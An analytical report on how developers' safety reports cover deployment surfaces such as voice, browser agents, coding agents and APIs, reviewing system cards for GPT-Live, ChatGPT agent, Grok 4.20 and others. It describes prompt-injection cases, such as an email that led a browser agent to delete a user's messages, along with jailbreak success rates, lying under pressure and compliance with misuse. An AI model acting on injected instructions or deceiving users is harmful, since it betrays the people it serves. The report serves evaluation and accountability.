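# Which modalities, tools and deployment surfaces AI safety testing covered, and how developers report it

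## Surfaces, configurations and what a safety report can say about them

Developers of large AI models publish many of their safety test results, usually in a document released with the model. The tests show, for example, how a model responds when someone asks for help with a weapon, or whether an attacker can trick it into leaking a user's data. People almost always use a model through products such as phone apps, voice assistants, coding programs and browser extensions, and each product surrounds the model with different software. A test result strictly holds only for the setup that testers used, so anyone relying on it for a particular product has to find out whether the developer tested that product, another one, or the model alone.

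### One model, several products

In the narrow sense, a model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine, which cannot go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering.

Claude Opus, a line of models from the US company Anthropic, is available in at least five forms, including a programming interface (API), a chat app, a coding agent and a browser extension. Software developers use the API to send requests to the model from their own programs. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, all current Claude models accept text and images through the API, return text and can call tools. In the Claude chat app, a person types a message and reads the reply. Claude Code, the coding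 agent, works in a terminal, a text window for giving a computer commands. Anthropic's August 2025 launch post, *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, says the browser extension can see the open page, click buttons and fill in forms.

The fifth form is voice mode. Until July 2026 it ran only on Claude Haiku, which Anthropic had picked for its speed. The company then extended it to Opus and Sonnet, always using the "fastest version" of the model the user selects, and connected it to services such as Gmail and Slack (*Think through hard problems in voice mode*, 2026). The API list contains no speech input or output, which suggests that separate software turns the user's speech into text and the reply back into speech. If so, errors in those conversions could occur only in voice mode.

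A model can be released in several of these forms on the same day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) covers the company's apps, its API and three cloud platforms, along with updates to Claude Code and new ways to use the model in Chrome, in Excel and on the desktop. OpenAI likewise offers GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, in ChatGPT Work (an agent for office tasks), in its coding agent Codex and through an API. But products under one brand may use different models. ChatGPT Voice on the desktop runs on a model called GPT-Live, according to MacRumors' *Claude Voice Mode Gains Opus and Sonnet Model Support* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-Live can direct several agents in ChatGPT Work or Codex on spoken instructions, so a spoken request may pass through more than one model before any action is taken.

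### Terms

A deployment surface, or surface, is a way for people or programs to access a model, together with the inputs, tools and safeguards that come with it. Anthropic's documentation, for example, refers to "all surfaces, including the Claude API and Claude Code". A fine-tuning API, which lets customers train a hosted model further on their own data, is also a surface, even though it isn't used for conversation.

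A modality is a form of input or output, such as text, speech, image or video. Modality is only one way surfaces differ. Text chat and a coding agent both work mainly in text, but the coding agent can alter files. Voice mode takes speech and can reach the same connected services as text chat.

A tool is something outside the model that it can call, such as web search, code execution or a user's files. Computer use means operating a graphical interface through screenshots, clicks and typing. Tools matter for safety because they let a model act as well as produce text. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, separates browser agents from chat products that only search the web. The chat products mostly retrieve and summarise information, while browser agents can run in the background, start on a trigger and carry out transactions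 directly.

The scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by feeding it steps, memory and tool results. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes widely used scaffolds as sharing a set of tools and a control loop that handles planning, tool calls and recovery from errors. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that one scaffold gives the model no tools and another gives it 35. Some scaffolds pass the model the full history of the work so far, while others pass a condensed version. Depending on the design, the user, the scaffold or the model decides each next step.

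Safeguards are protections outside the model's own training, such as input and output filters, monitoring and account bans. They too are features of a surface more than of a model. For instance, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that, by default, Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API does not have that filter.

A configuration is the exact setup that testers examine: the model version, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which precede anything the user writes), scaffold, tools, modality, and whether safeguards are on or off. The model version needs care because one product name can cover many snapshots, which are fixed, identifiable versions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.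 Of the seven companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both an API and a comparable chatbot, none discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*). *M* is the model's weights, *S* is everything built around them (prompt, memory, tools, user interface) and *C* is the context: who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision. They give the example of two medical assistants with identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction to the model and returns the first answer. The other has the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies, and withholds a recommendation until it has them. Unless *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference, evaluating *M* alone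 cannot distinguish the two assistants, so the three parts need to be kept apart.

The logic is hard to dispute, but it establishes only that behaviour can differ, not how much it does in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues add a small experiment of 180 transcripts with three models and four scaffolds. One scaffold, a prompt that asks the model to help users check its answers, raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum and left another's unchanged. So a scaffold's effect on one model does not predict its effect on another. The experiment measured helpfulness in checking answers, not harmful behaviour.

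Testers may still have good reasons to work outside the product. *Claw-Eval* runs all its models in its own scaffold because commercial scaffolds differ in their tools and retry rules and change between releases. A score obtained in a commercial scaffold reflects the company's engineering as well as the model, and nobody can reproduce it after the next update. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an exercise in which testers chose a simple agent with minimal guardrails to bring basic safety problems to the surface. Such results can be sound even if they don't describe a product that customers can buy, so a report needs to state the configuration.

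### The main kinds of safety test

In a refusal test, testers send a model requests it should decline, such as one for instructions on committing a crime. They count how often it declines, and frequently also how often it mistakenly declines harmless requests.

Prompt-injection tests concern instructions that an attacker hides in content an agent reads, such as a web page, to redirect it. In one successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Claude in Chrome, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking. Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them, according to figures from August 2025. For the later model Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports a success rate below 0.08% on an internal test that combines attack techniques known to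 work. The two tests used different attacks, so their success rates are not directly comparable. A chat window without tools or uploads leaves little scope for prompt-injection testing, because third-party content reaches the model only if the user pastes it in.

Dangerous-capability tests examine whether a model could give serious help with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers often compare the results with thresholds set in advance. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) uses four ratings from Low to Critical, and OpenAI's rule at the time was to deploy only models rated Medium or lower after mitigations. Testers may remove safeguards to measure what the model can do at its most capable. Abraham and Bucknall note that some figures in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest values across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. Such figures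 estimate the worst case and don't describe any surface on sale.

In red teaming, people try to make the model or product fail by any means they can think of. It overlaps with the other kinds of testing. For example, Anthropic describes its injection tests on the browser extension as red teaming.

### From model cards to system cards

The practice of publishing such results in a standard document goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. The paper proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of what it is for, who should use it, which uses are out of scope, and how well it performs for different groups of people and under different conditions. It includes two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that scores comments for toxicity.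 Each describes the intended use in a few lines. The toxicity card, for instance, recommends the program as an aid to human moderators and rules out fully automated moderation.

Mitchell and colleagues already asked for something close to results by surface. Their cards have a "factors" section for details such as the camera or microphone that captures the input and the environment the model works in, because a face detector, for example, may do worse in poor light. A developer can work through such factors one at a time for a smile detector. This is harder for a general-purpose model, because its intended use is nearly open-ended and customers use the API to build products that the developer has never seen. Even among the developer's own products, the five forms of Claude Opus and the four kinds of test above give twenty combinations, before counting model versions or the eleven language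 options of voice mode. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted a new card with every new version, citing the toxicity scorer, whose early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and whose later version did much better.

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model or product and what it found. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product come together. Meta's 22 cards cover systems with fairly definite jobs, such as ranking posts on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for the reports that accompany their new models, which cover capabilities, red teaming, prompt injection and tests by outside organisations. These reports have grown longer, and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than two hundred pages. Google calls its counterpart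 a model card, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, so a document's title does not reliably show whether it describes a model or a product. OpenAI says its GPT-4o card is meant to provide an end-to-end safety assessment, and that it evaluates new models and builds in safeguards before deploying them "in ChatGPT or the API". Readers still have to work out which results apply to each of these two surfaces.

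### The four possible statuses of a surface

For any surface and any safety test, a developer can state in a published report that it ran the test there before launch, that it did so after launch, or that it relies on a result from another surface. It can also say nothing about that test on that surface.

Anthropic tested Claude in Chrome for prompt injection before launch and published the results in the post that opened the extension to 1,000 pilot users. "Before launch" is ambiguous without a date, however, because the company extended access to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to all paid plans in December. A test in October would have come after the pilot began but before most customers had access.

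Anthropic also tested the same product after launch. When it widened access in November, it published a comparison of the new version with the original launch configuration, using an attacker program that tries and combines many known techniques. Later tests like this can be more demanding than those available at launch, but their results cannot help people who used the product in the meantime.

An inherited result is a test result that the developer obtained on one surface and relies on for another. Suppose a developer runs refusal tests in text chat and states that they also cover voice mode because the same model answers in both. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know where the developer ran the tests and why the results should apply to voice mode. "The same model" may be a loose description if the product selects the fastest version, as Claude's voice mode does.

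Readers learn least about a surface that the report does not mention. The July 2026 post on voice mode, for example, describes models, languages and connected services, and explains that Claude asks for permission before it uses a connected tool, but it contains no safety test results. A help page from Anthropic adds that the usage policy applies in voice mode and that the usual systems for detecting misuse monitor conversations. Readers cannot tell from this whether anyone tested these safeguards on spoken requests. Anthropic may have run such tests without publishing them, relied on results from text, or run none.

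A developer can test a surface without anyone outside the company knowing. For example, Anthropic must have run its 123 test cases for the browser extension before it published them on 25 August 2025. An accurate table of publicly reported tests compiled the day before would have shown no result for the extension, even though Anthropic had already tested it.

Staufer and colleagues make this distinction in their catalogue, writing "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" only for a confirmed absence. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of 30 sent substantive comments, so most of the gaps remained. Abraham and Bucknall similarly caution that their scores measure what outsiders can observe, not a company's internal practice.

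A surface's testing status can differ from one test to another. Anthropic's pilot post gives prompt-injection results for the browser extension but no refusal results, so readers can't tell from the post whether Anthropic tested refusals there. A coverage statement therefore has to list, for each test, the surfaces on which the developer ran it.

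## Reports written for one product: voice, computer use and agents

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published several single-product reports, on voice conversation, browser control and a general agent. These reports show in detail how a test can depart from the product even when both have the same name, although coverage should be easy to state when there is only one surface to account for. Across the reports, the developers tested a voice model on synthetic speech, measured an agent's resistance to attack without its filters, and relied on results from an older model.

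### GPT-4o: text tests read aloud

GPT-4o processes text, images and audio in one neural network, so it can take in a spoken question without a separate transcription program. When OpenAI published the model's system card in August 2024, it was trying out this ability, called Advanced Voice Mode, with a limited group of ChatGPT users. OpenAI's existing safety tests consisted largely of text.

OpenAI converted the prompts in these tests to speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system, gave the recordings to GPT-4o, and scored the words of its replies. It evaluated the sound of the replies only when the sound mattered, as in tests of whether the model copied someone's voice.

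In the card, OpenAI acknowledges several weaknesses in the method. A synthetic voice reads equations, code and heavily formatted text badly, so a wrong answer may come from the speech program rather than GPT-4o. OpenAI skipped or rewrote such prompts. Synthetic prompts may also lack features of real calls, such as changes of intonation, background noise or other people talking. Transcripts of the replies leave out sound effects and sudden changes of voice. OpenAI repeated its tests with 27 English voice samples from speakers of many countries and found no overall difference in the model's safety behaviour. But Voice Engine generated those prompts too, so the check covered accent and left out the noise of an ordinary call.

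OpenAI published two sets of refusal scores comparing text with audio. In the body of the card, 95% of the answers to text prompts and 93% of the answers to spoken prompts were safe, and the model avoided refusing harmless requests in 81% of cases for text and 82% for speech. An appendix describes the same method in nearly the same words, but the scores are 99% and 100% for safety and 89% and 91% for harmless requests. Speech scores slightly below text on safety in the first set and slightly above it in the second. OpenAI does not explain why the two sets differ, give the number of prompts, or state whether its moderation filter, which reads transcripts of both sides of a voice conversation, was active during the tests. The figures support OpenAI's conclusion that refusals learned in text carry over to speech, at least for clean recordings, but they are too rough to show whether a small gap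 remains.

The gap might be larger in some conditions, since the card also reports that poor sound quality, background noise, echoes and interruptions while the model was speaking seemed to weaken its safety behaviour. OpenAI calls this evidence anecdotal and gives no figures for it, so it measured safety least in the conditions most like a phone call in the street.

Some of the tests have no counterpart in text. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to imitate the user's voice, and OpenAI added a classifier that compares the output with the approved voices and cuts off the conversation if they differ. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse requests to identify people by voice. An early version correctly refused 83% of these requests, and the deployed version 98%.

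The dangerous-capability tests, by contrast, mostly left speech out. OpenAI tested hacking, biological threats and autonomous action on the model's text capabilities. The outside assessments by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models, followed the release of a version that produced only text. OpenAI did test persuasion in speech, in a study with more than 3,800 participants in the United States. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by people, and spoken conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice mode Low for persuasion and text marginally Medium, but because it had changed the study design for voice, the two ratings do not show that speech persuades less than text. It tested medical questions only in text and wrote that further work would have to show whether the results extend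 to audio.

The red teaming came closest to testing the product itself. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked in four phases from March to June 2024. In the first three phases, they used an internal tool to test successive versions of the model, first in single exchanges and then in longer conversations. In the last phase, 65 testers used Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, in real time, with audio and video input. OpenAI does not report this phase's findings separately, so readers can't tell from the card whether the app behaved differently from the internal tool. Red teaming of the API was still going on when OpenAI published the card.

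### GPT-Live: real voices and a second model

Nearly two years later, OpenAI replaced the models behind Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. Both are full-duplex, so they can listen and speak at the same time. For web searches or harder questions, they hand the work to a stronger text model and speak the result, which OpenAI calls delegation. The stronger model was at first GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Thurrott (2026), a technology news site, reported that the older voice mode remained available for conversations with video or screen sharing and that the new one did not yet support connected apps.

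OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two new sets of content tests. OpenAI built the first from recordings of users who had agreed to share their voice conversations, after removing personal information. For the second, it wrote prompts based on its safety policies, including rare and difficult cases, and converted them to speech, much as it had done for GPT-4o. It ran both sets on the new models and their predecessors. The table gives the larger model's scores, on a scale where 1 is best.

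| Category | Real users: older voice mode | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: older voice mode | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
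| Hate | no score | no score | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | no score | no score | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The score for emotional reliance, meaning users' dependence on the AI for emotional support, fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real recordings. OpenAI says that neither this fall nor the smaller model's drop on sexual content, from 0.97 to 0.95, is statistically significant. Without the number of recordings, a reader cannot tell whether the test was large enough to reliably detect a decline of 0.06.

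The choice of prompts also tilts the comparison towards the new models. OpenAI built the real-user set around cases that the older voice models handled imperfectly, and it aimed the synthetic set at areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. It intended the tests to be hard and warns that the scores do not reflect ordinary use. But a new model of equal average quality would probably do better than its predecessor on prompts picked for the predecessor's failures. The published figures don't show how much of the rise on illicit behaviour, from 0.74 to 0.97, comes from this selection. The fall on emotional reliance is harder to dismiss, because it happened on a test that should have favoured GPT-Live-1.

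On synthetic speech, by contrast, the emotional-reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI's plausible explanation is that its synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations tend to be longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. It therefore cautions that strong synthetic scores "may not translate to production behavior". The same caution applies to the GPT-4o card's comparison of text and audio, which relied on synthetic speech.

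It is unclear whether the models received the real recordings as audio or as transcripts. OpenAI writes that it would "transcribe the audio, generate the model's response, and evaluate that response for safety", which, taken in order, means that the model answered a written transcript. But OpenAI calls the tests "voice-native" in the card and "audio-native" in the launch post, and it describes the synthetic set, which certainly used audio input, as similar apart from the origin of the prompts. This suggests that the model received the audio and the transcript was for the graders. If the model received only a transcript, the tests left out users' tone, their pauses and the noise around them, which are the features that set real speech apart from a text test.

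#### Safeguards on and off

GPT-Live's safeguards check what the user and the model say as they speak, and can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken warning or end the call. OpenAI does not report how often these checks work or whether they were running during the content tests.

OpenAI says its red teamers tested the models without system-level protections, to probe the safety training alone. They began with a version that had no safety training, then did two later rounds of testing. Their tests included child-like voices, impersonation, scams, attempts to identify speakers and distorted audio. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, without giving scores or the number of testers. Because the protections were off, the exercise gives little evidence of how often a harmful reply would reach someone using the app, but it does test how the model behaves if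 the filters miss something.

#### With delegation and without

The content tests and the dangerous-capability assessment cover different configurations of the product. OpenAI says the evaluations in the card show how the models perform with delegation, to match the way people use them, but it does not name the model or the reasoning level behind the scores. At launch, users could choose between a fast setting, with GPT-5.5 Instant in the background, and two slower ones with GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI planned to replace the background model whenever a newer one came out, so the scores may not hold after a replacement.

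OpenAI's finding under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing capabilities that could cause severe harm, covers only the voice models. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither model could plausibly rate High for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement "when operating without delegation". The card gives no test scores to support this conclusion. For the full product, OpenAI relies on the safeguards of the stronger model that handles delegated tasks. For biology, it adds monitors that can end a call. For cybersecurity, it says the voice models themselves cannot run code and have little access to tools. The card reports no dangerous-capability results for a voice model and the stronger model working together, although ChatGPT users talk to that combination.

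OpenAI says it ran no capability tests for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do the work of AI researchers, on GPT-Live-1 and the mini version. It explains that both are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking "across several intelligence evaluations", which it does not name. This assumes that a model with weaker general scores than GPT-5.5 Thinking will not outperform it on the skipped tests.

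OpenAI also committed to reassessing its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools. In September 2026 it opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, who can choose the tools, the software that runs the agent and the background model, which can come from another company. The announcement, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), reports speed and task scores but no safety results, and does not mention a reassessment. OpenAI may have done one without publishing it. The commitment covers tools given to the voice models directly, so OpenAI could also regard tools used by the background model as outside it.

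A successor, GPT-Live-1.1, followed in October 2026 with its own card. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, citing an analysis by i-SCOOP, reports that the API version improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories while the ChatGPT version became significantly worse in four. Those four are sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*. These accounts are second-hand and don't explain how the two versions differ. If they are accurate, customers who build on the API cannot use the ChatGPT scores to judge the API version, or the reverse. Emotional reliance is again among the weak points, though OpenAI had found the earlier decline there not significant.

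### Gemini 2.5 Computer Use: scores for performance, descriptions for safety

Google DeepMind released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model to developers in October 2025. It made the model by further training Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, to operate user interfaces, and optimised it mainly for web browsers. The model also showed promise on mobile apps, but it did not yet support control of a whole desktop computer.

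Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) breaks down performance by environment. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the model completed 69.0% on the official leaderboard and 65.7% in tests by an outside company, Browserbase. On WebVoyager, another web benchmark, the two figures were 88.9% and 79.9%. OpenAI's computer-use agent scored 61.3% on the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard and 44.3% in Browserbase's tests. Google DeepMind's model reached 69.7% on Android phone tasks, and the card's entry for a desktop benchmark lists operating-system control as not yet supported. Google DeepMind says such results are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions, and it links to a separate document describing each set-up.

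The safety part of the card has nothing comparable. Google DeepMind writes that because the model derives from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it relies on the ethics and safety evaluations reported for that model. It adds that teams carried out automated tests, human red teaming and a pre-release review. Google DeepMind also says it will present results from some internal safety evaluations, but it then describes risks and countermeasures and gives no scores. Prompt injection is the first risk listed, but Google DeepMind does not report how often the attack succeeded in the browser or on a phone.

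Gemini 2.5 Pro's results may well indicate how the computer-use model handles hateful or dangerous text, because the two models share most of their training. They are a weaker guide to whether the computer-use model will press the wrong button or follow instructions on a malicious page. The card's only argument for carrying the results over is the models' shared origin. Its performance table shows that the same model can score nine points lower on the same benchmark when someone else runs it, which is a reason for caution about results from a different model on different tasks.

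A monitoring system outside the model reviews its proposed actions, forbids some, asks for human confirmation of others and blocks known dangerous sites. Google DeepMind also trained the model to ask before purchases, downloads or messages, but it describes this as training the model to follow a developer's instructions to seek confirmation, so the protection on a given website depends partly on the customer's system prompt. The terms of use prohibit developers from bypassing a required confirmation. The card includes no test of how often the model asks when it should.

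Google DeepMind excluded the model from assessment under its Frontier Safety Framework, its procedure for severe risks from advanced models. Its reason is that customers can use the model only through the Computer Use tool, which limits it to controlling browser and mobile interfaces. As with the self-improvement tests on GPT-Live, readers can see that an assessment is missing and why, but this doesn't establish whether the reason is sufficient.

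### ChatGPT agent: one product, several tools

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. It had more ways to act than Google DeepMind's browser model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* lists a visual browser operated by clicking, a text browser for simpler searches, a terminal for running code, direct access to APIs, and connectors to services such as a user's cloud storage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is correspondingly long, and its evidence varies from tool to tool.

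The card opens with refusal tests in conversation form, on which the agent mostly did better than OpenAI o3, an earlier model in the same family. In long conversations resembling real use, it gave safe answers to 82.6% of requests for help with non-violent crime, compared with 73.9% for o3. It also scored at least 97.9% on every category of a new test combining text and images. OpenAI does not state whether the agent had its browser and terminal during these tests. OpenAI wrote further tests of whether the agent declines to carry out tasks, which is different from refusing in chat. The agent refused 97.0% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89.0% of high-stakes ones such as transferring money between accounts. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks when it ran on o3.

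OpenAI broke down the prompt injection results by tool. Each figure below is the share of attacks that the model resisted.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator on o3 | Operator on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text browser: irrelevant or data-stealing instructions on synthetic pages | 99.5% | no score | no score |
| Visual browser: irrelevant instructions | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Visual browser: theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
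| Visual browser: theft of data the agent would first have to fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The text browser's near-perfect score comes from machine-written examples, while the visual browser was tested on scenarios that red teamers had found, so the scores do not show that the text browser is safer. The new agent did worse than Operator on o3 on both kinds of data theft, and it failed a third of the time in the hardest test. OpenAI says these results measure only the model's behaviour, not the product's full set of protections. Fewer attacks would presumably succeed with filters, user confirmations and other limits, but the card gives no figure for the complete product.

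OpenAI describes restrictions on the other tools but gives no injection results for them. The terminal could send only requests that fetch data, and only to download images or certain datasets. OpenAI mentions that an attacker might extract private data from connectors, but reports no separate test of them. It disabled ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch so that an attacker could not extract its contents. OpenAI said it might revisit both the terminal limits and the memory setting, but the card gives no injection results for the agent with either one relaxed. Outside cybersecurity firms also red-teamed the agent for prompt injection, but OpenAI withheld the details so as not to help attackers.

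OpenAI did measure one of the protections, confirmation requests, on its own. The agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that required it and before virtually all critical actions, such as payments. OpenAI thinks the 91.0% figure is too low because of flaws in the test. OpenAI had no such figure for "Watch Mode", which pauses the agent on sensitive sites such as online banking if the user stops paying attention.

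Testing was much fuller for biological weapons, the one area in which OpenAI treated the agent as High risk. Sixteen red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety used a pre-release version of the product's web interface. This version had safety training and early versions of the filters, and tools were active in every conversation. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI patched each of these or judged the content acceptable. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the safeguards and found three partial weaknesses. In another test, people without biology training answered questions on making two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. On abrin, the average score was 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, the average was 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. The study was too small to detect anything but a large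 effect, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit to an attacker.

UK AISI's testing showed that a weakness in one product can also appear in another. Its first rounds used o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, and over four rounds it found seven universal attacks, each a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. All seven later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched them before release or soon after, but did not give dates. These failures carried over between products, but that does not mean a passed test would carry over as reliably.

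OpenAI often changed the product for its dangerous-capability tests. It used versions trained not to refuse, and in the hacking tests it focused on results without web browsing, because a model that can look up a published solution may score well without any skill. That is sensible for measuring skill, but people who use ChatGPT agent always have browsing available, and an attacker could use it to find published solutions.

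The product may also have changed while outsiders were testing it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, evaluated a version without refusals through the ChatGPT platform. During two of its question sets, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after a single step of about fifteen seconds. It scored lower than o3 on those sets, and those scores may come from a different configuration than SecureBio's other results.

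## Reports written for general-purpose models

A report on a general-purpose model has more deployment surfaces to cover than a report on a single product. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is eight pages long and gives most of its results for only one of the model's two modes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is many times longer and has results for chat, coding, computer use and work by OpenAI's employees.

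### Grok 4.20: two modes, unevenly tested

Grok 4.20 can handle a request with one instance (single-agent mode) or with several subagents that each have their own instructions (multi-agent mode). xAI writes in the card, "Unless stated, we conduct evaluations in single-agent mode." It compares the two modes on nine measures. Lower scores are better on all nine, and a dash marks a result that xAI left out.

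| Measure | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a "user jailbreak" | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The same, with a "system jailbreak" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AgentHarm: malicious tasks carried out | 0.30 | – |
| AgentDojo: successful prompt injections | 0.33 | – |
| MASK: lies told under pressure | 0.27 | – |
| Answers changed after a misleading hint | 0.04 | 0.03 |
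| Answers that shift with the user's stated belief | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 0.19 | 0.26 |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. A user jailbreak is presumably placed in the user's message, and a system jailbreak in the system prompt.

MASK gives a model a reason to lie, then compares its answer with the one it gives without that reason. xAI says it has no multi-agent score for MASK because the test overrides the system prompt, which interferes with the subagents' instructions. It doesn't explain the other two blanks. In AgentHarm, testers ask the model to carry out openly malicious tasks such as fraud, and AgentDojo tests prompt injection. AgentHarm and AgentDojo are the only tests in the table in which the model acts through tools.

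The obstacle may have been technical there too, since both benchmarks come with their own simulated tools. But xAI writes that it evaluated the model in both settings during development, with access to its internal tools in each, so it may have unpublished multi-agent results.

The single-agent scores may not be a reliable substitute for the missing multi-agent scores. The two modes score almost the same on chat refusals, which gives some support for using them. But the multi-agent mode is clearly worse on the last measure, and none of the six measures with both scores involves taking an action. Several subagents reading web pages give an attacker more places to plant an instruction, but one subagent might also notice that another has gone wrong. The card has no evidence on which effect is stronger.

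Even in single-agent mode, Grok answered almost none of the harmful chat requests but carried out 30% of the malicious AgentHarm tasks, which testers ran without jailbreaks. The gap may come partly from differences in the wording and subject of the requests, since the chat set, which xAI reused from an earlier model, consists of several thousand single messages in six languages. Still, the chat score would not have been enough to predict the agent score.

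Grok 4.20 was also more likely to go along with misuse when the system prompt encouraged it. In an automated audit, a program built scenarios that pressed the model to misbehave. The model went along with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios and 18% of the agent scenarios, but in 32% when the system prompt encouraged it, compared with 16% for the older Grok 4 under the same condition. xAI attributes the rise to better obedience to system prompts. The developer writes the system prompt in a consumer app, but the customer writes it on an API, so API customers would be most able to exploit this weakness. xAI states that Grok 4.20 was available through its web and mobile apps, although its note on acceptable use also covers the API. The near-perfect score on system jailbreaks does not rule out the weakness, because that test used fixed templates and single messages.

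xAI tested the model for dangerous capabilities (knowledge of biology and chemistry, hacking and manipulation) in single-agent mode only, before adding safeguards. The model's success rate on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, was 53%, up from 43% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that it does not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. Yet xAI opens the card by crediting Grok's reasoning and "multi-agent capabilities" for its state-of-the-art performance. If several agents working together solve harder problems than one, the tests left out the mode most likely to score higher.

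Grok 4.20 accepts text and images and replies in text. On grok.com and x.com it can also generate images through a tool called Grok Imagine and analyse videos posted on X. xAI reports no safety results for either tool, so readers can't tell whether Grok passes a forbidden request on to the image generator, whether the generator would refuse it, or whether text in a video can redirect the model. The only relevant score for image input, on a test of reading figures from biology papers, rose from 0.29 to 0.66. That test measures a capability, and the model card has no refusal test that uses images. Outside testers worked with an early version of the model, but the card does not include their findings.

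### GPT-6 Astra: chat, agents and internal use

OpenAI sells Astra through ChatGPT, Codex, the Responses API and the Chat Completions API. On its launch page, OpenAI also promoted the model's computer use and announced an update to the Codex scaffold to make it faster. The card covers most of these surfaces.

For text chat, OpenAI tested Astra on difficult requests from real conversations, without system-level safeguards. Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety evaluations. The tests for users under 18 kept that age group's protections in place. OpenAI also ran a set of jailbreaks on the model without other safeguards. Astra resisted 98.2% of the attacks in the most severe biology category, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As in the GPT-Live tests, the selection favours the newer model, since OpenAI's attacker programs wrote these prompts to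 defeat older ones. To check that Astra had not merely learned the attacks in training, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training.

For images, OpenAI reused a test it had introduced with ChatGPT agent, which combines text and pictures in forbidden requests. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hate, but OpenAI describes that difference as not statistically significant. The test covers replies in a conversation, so it is weak evidence about safety during computer use.

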